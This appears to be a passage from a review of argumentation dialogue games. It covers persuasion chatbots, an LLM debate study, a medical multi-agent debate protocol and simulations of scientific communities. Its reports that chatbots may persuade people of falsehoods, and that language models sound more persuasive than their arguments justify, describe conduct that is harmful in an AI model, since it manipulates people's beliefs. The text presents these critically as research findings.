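Researchers in this field still evaluate their systems with formal proofs more often than with trials on people. Xydis and colleagues list eight papers that use formal proofs and five that test a system on people.

In one trial, people played a treasure-hunting game with a robot partner. Either could assert an argument, which the other could accept, challenge or attack. Arguing improved the system's performance and made people more satisfied with it, but neither improvement was related to whether people could get explanations from the robot. The benefit may have come from coordinating plans rather than from hearing reasons.

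Most of the other trials tested chatbots designed to persuade people. One chatbot chose counterarguments that addressed the user's worries, and it was more likely to change people's attitudes than a chatbot that ignored those worries. Another discussed the ethics of artificial intelligence, and 40–50% of participants had changed their opinions after talking with it. These results show that a program can persuade people, but it might be persuading them of something false. Most of these chatbots also never calculate which of their arguments are acceptable, so the trials don't test the verdicts of dialogue games.

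### Language models as players

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing a game in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*. They turned Prakken's account of persuasion dialogue into a program called PERSUASIO, which 13 computer science students and nine versions of three language models used to debate government intervention in British healthcare, immigration and welfare. Of the 192 debates, 144 were between models, 36 between a student and a model, and 12 between students. The students did not know whether their opponent was a model or another student.

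Players wrote ordinary sentences, and a language model classified each one as a type of move and updated the commitment stores. As in pure persuasion, a player lost only by giving in. The debate was a draw if nobody had given in after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes when a person was playing.

Robinson and colleagues also showed pairs of excerpts to 3,234 people, who gave 9,702 judgements about which speaker was more persuasive. They then ranked the 22 debaters twice, once by these judgements and once by wins in the game. Both rankings give each debater *i* a strength θᵢ, chosen to fit the results as well as possible when

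probability that *i* beats *j* = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

This makes it possible to compare debaters who never met. The two rankings differ a lot:

| Debater | Rank by readers' judgements | Rank by wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with several cooperating agents and a database of arguments | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, with the same additions | 2 | 14 |
| Student 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Student 9 | 22 | 10 |

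Readers ranked all nine versions of the models above every student, but students took five of the top ten places when debaters were ranked by wins. The two rankings put 38% of all pairs of debaters in opposite orders, compared with about half for two unrelated rankings.

Robinson and colleagues conclude that language models sound more persuasive than the quality of their arguments justifies. Readers found the models persuasive, and de Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, also report that models can sway both opponents and audiences. But the ranking by wins is a poor measure of how good the arguments were, because a player who never concedes can't lose. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some models may concede more readily than others. Players also can't reply to an argument with a counterargument. A critic can ask for reasons for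 a premise, but can't argue that the premises fail to support the conclusion.

Prakken's running score, which depends on whether each attack has an answer, would pick winners more fairly, but the players would need a move for counterarguments. The study also has no significance tests, covers only one political topic, and uses models from 2024 and 2025, so its exact rankings don't mean much.

*The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) examines how meaningful agreement between models is. In one example, three agents running on the same language model recommend the drug atropine for a slow heartbeat but give three incompatible accounts of how it works. Lumer would not call this a justified consensus, because the agents share a conclusion but not the reasons for it.

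Wang and Yang wrote a protocol to get agents to share reasons when they debate medical questions. Each agent must state a claim and cite a medical fact that supports it. In the debate round, it must also agree with, disagree with or extend a specific claim by another agent, and if it disagrees, it must cite a fact of its own. It may change its answer only if it has seen better support for another answer or found a factual error in its own reasoning. Krabbe's account of retraction also allows changes of mind but restricts them.

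Wang and Yang compared this with ordinary debate on 500 exam questions. They used one program to measure how similar the agents' reasoning was, on a scale where 1 means identical, and another to flag contradictions.

| | Similarity before debate | Similarity after | Contradictions before | Contradictions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 0.801 | 0.787 | 10.4% | 3.5% |
| With the protocol | 0.835 | 0.912 | 11.7% | 9.8% |

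Ordinary debate removed most of the contradictions but left the agents' reasoning slightly less alike. The protocol made their reasoning more alike and reduced contradictions a little. The pattern was the same on a second set of 499 questions. On a score combining the two measures, the protocol beat ordinary debate by 1.4 standard deviations on the first set and 1.6 on the second.

These effects are large, but it's not clear how much they mean. Agents that have to write in the same format will probably sound more alike whatever they think. When medically trained people rated 50 pairs of answers, their ratings correlated only weakly (0.26) with the combined score. The low figure for contradictions after ordinary debate is also misleading, because it leaves out the roughly 15% of questions on which no two agents agreed. Agents can also reason the same way and all be wrong.

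The protocol has no commitment store either. Wang and Yang's software logs the claims for later analysis, but an agent can drop a claim without retracting it. Adding a store and comparing the results would be an easy way to test directly whether recording commitments helps.

### Simulated scientific communities

In an agent-based model, many simple agents follow rules, and researchers look at what the group ends up doing. Dupuis de Tarlé, Michelini and colleagues, in the *Journal of Applied Logics* (2025), review models in which the agents exchange arguments. One of these, ArgABM, represents a scientific community choosing between rival theories. AnneMarie Borg, Daniel Frey, Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer designed it to work like this:

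1. Each theory is a tree of arguments with a starting argument at the root. Arguments in one tree can attack arguments in another, but at first the agents don't know about most of the arguments or attacks.
2. Agents start at the roots and explore the branches, finding arguments and attacks as they go.
3. They share what they find with the agents they are connected to.
4. Each agent works out how well each theory stands up to the attacks it knows about, and decides which theory to work on next.

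Borg and colleagues varied how many connections the agents had. Within a certain range of set-ups, better-connected communities were more likely to settle on the best theory. Communities of deceptive agents did worse than honest ones, but they also improved with more connections.

Kevin Zollman had found the opposite in earlier simulations, in which agents shared data instead of arguments. When the problem was hard, communities with fewer connections did better because they kept a variety of views for longer. Research on stomach ulcers shows why this might happen. In 1954 the physician Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in more than 1,000 stomach samples, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and turned out to be right. In a well-connected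 community, everybody hears a result like Palmer's and may abandon the theory before anyone finds the flaw, whereas somebody in a poorly connected community may keep working on it.

Good connections also spread the answer to an objection once somebody has found it, so it isn't obvious which effect should be stronger. In a later model, where agents produce new arguments as they go, communities did worse when their opinions were more diverse, which also conflicts with Zollman's result. Until researchers know which assumptions cause the difference, it would be unwise to reorganise a real field based on any of these models.

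Another model simulates scientists who argue only for their own side. In each round, the agents try to add an argument to a public debate between two theories. Unbiased communities usually settle on the stronger theory, which is harder to attack and easier to defend. Biased agents always attack the theory they oppose. If enough of them support the weaker theory at the start, they produce so many arguments that they usually convince everyone else. Rejecting low-quality arguments reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In this model, the desire to win helps a community only if the two sides are similar in size.

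### What the agents forget

Michael Mäs and Andreas Flache simulated a debate about a single issue. Their agents mostly talk to others with similar opinions, and each has a limited memory. When an agent hears a new argument, it forgets the oldest one. Its opinion is

(arguments for − arguments against) / arguments remembered

In one run, 100 agents started out neutral. There were 30 arguments on each side, and each agent could remember 10. After 30,000 steps the agents had split into two camps at opposite extremes.

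A smaller example shows how forgetting contributes to this. Ann, Bob and Lucy can each remember five arguments. Ann and Lucy each start with four arguments for and one against, so their opinions are 0.6. Bob starts with three for and two against, so his is 0.2. After five exchanges, Bob and Lucy remember only arguments in favour, so their opinions are both 1. But together the three start with seven different arguments for and four against. If they remembered all eleven, each would have an opinion of 3/11, or about 0.27, which is less extreme than Ann's and Lucy's starting opinions.

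A commitment store would counter this by keeping old arguments on the record, if people go back and read it. Mäs and Flache's agents have nothing like it. In most of these models, an agent's "commitments" are the arguments or claims it privately accepts. The agents usually pass on an argument without waiting for a reply, and no agent can demand a reason from another or hold it to what it said earlier. The models are therefore about how arguments spread, and they don't test whether the rules of a dialogue game help.

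A few models come closer. In one by Kopecky, new arguments must be consistent with all the arguments that agents have already exchanged. Arguing from premises the other side accepted brought the community together, while arguing from one's own premises tended to divide it. This gives some support to the advice of Pera and of Walton and Krabbe to build on the other side's concessions. But when Kopecky's agents accept an argument's premises, they must either accept its conclusion or give up a premise. They can't attack the inference, as scientists often want to do when an argument is built from their own concessions.

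In a model called DIAL, agents bet some of their reputation on a statement, others can attack it, and the agents nearby vote on who won. A better reputation lets an agent reach a larger audience. When agents gained reputation mainly by winning debates, a few leaders usually ended up with most of it. When they gained it mainly by agreeing with their neighbours, the community tended to split into like-minded groups. Because a vote decides the winner, the model can't show whether the leaders had the better arguments.

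### Testing a game on a real controversy

Neither review describes anyone running a full scientific controversy through a game with commitment stores. The debate about chemical X was invented, and Pera discussed historical cases without a complete protocol. The closest example is Polemicist, a program based on the BBC radio programme *The Moral Maze*. Analysts mapped the arguments speakers made in real episodes. The user acts as moderator and can ask a speaker for an opinion or the reasons behind it, and the program answers from the map.

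Researchers could do something similar with the dispute about ulcers. Two teams would separately translate the published papers into moves. How often they agreed would show whether the moves are clear enough to use, and the passages that fitted no move would show what the game leaves out. The researchers could then calculate the verdict for each year using Prakken's running score, the method of rounds and the Agora's labels, and compare the results with what textbooks said at the time and what later research found.

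A test of the game would also need to compare it with a simpler method, such as counting the papers on each side. If the count predicted later findings just as well, the game might still help people follow the argument, but its verdicts would not improve the predictions. The test would have to include theories that failed as well as ones that recovered, because a game that never rejected a theory would do very well on cases like ulcers, where the theory recovered.

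Hindsight would be hard to avoid, because anyone who translates Palmer's paper today knows about the stain and may read later doubts into what people wrote in 1954. Language models could translate far more papers than people could, but their training data also includes the outcome. It would be safer to choose several disputes that are still open, publish each game's verdicts now, and check them in ten years.
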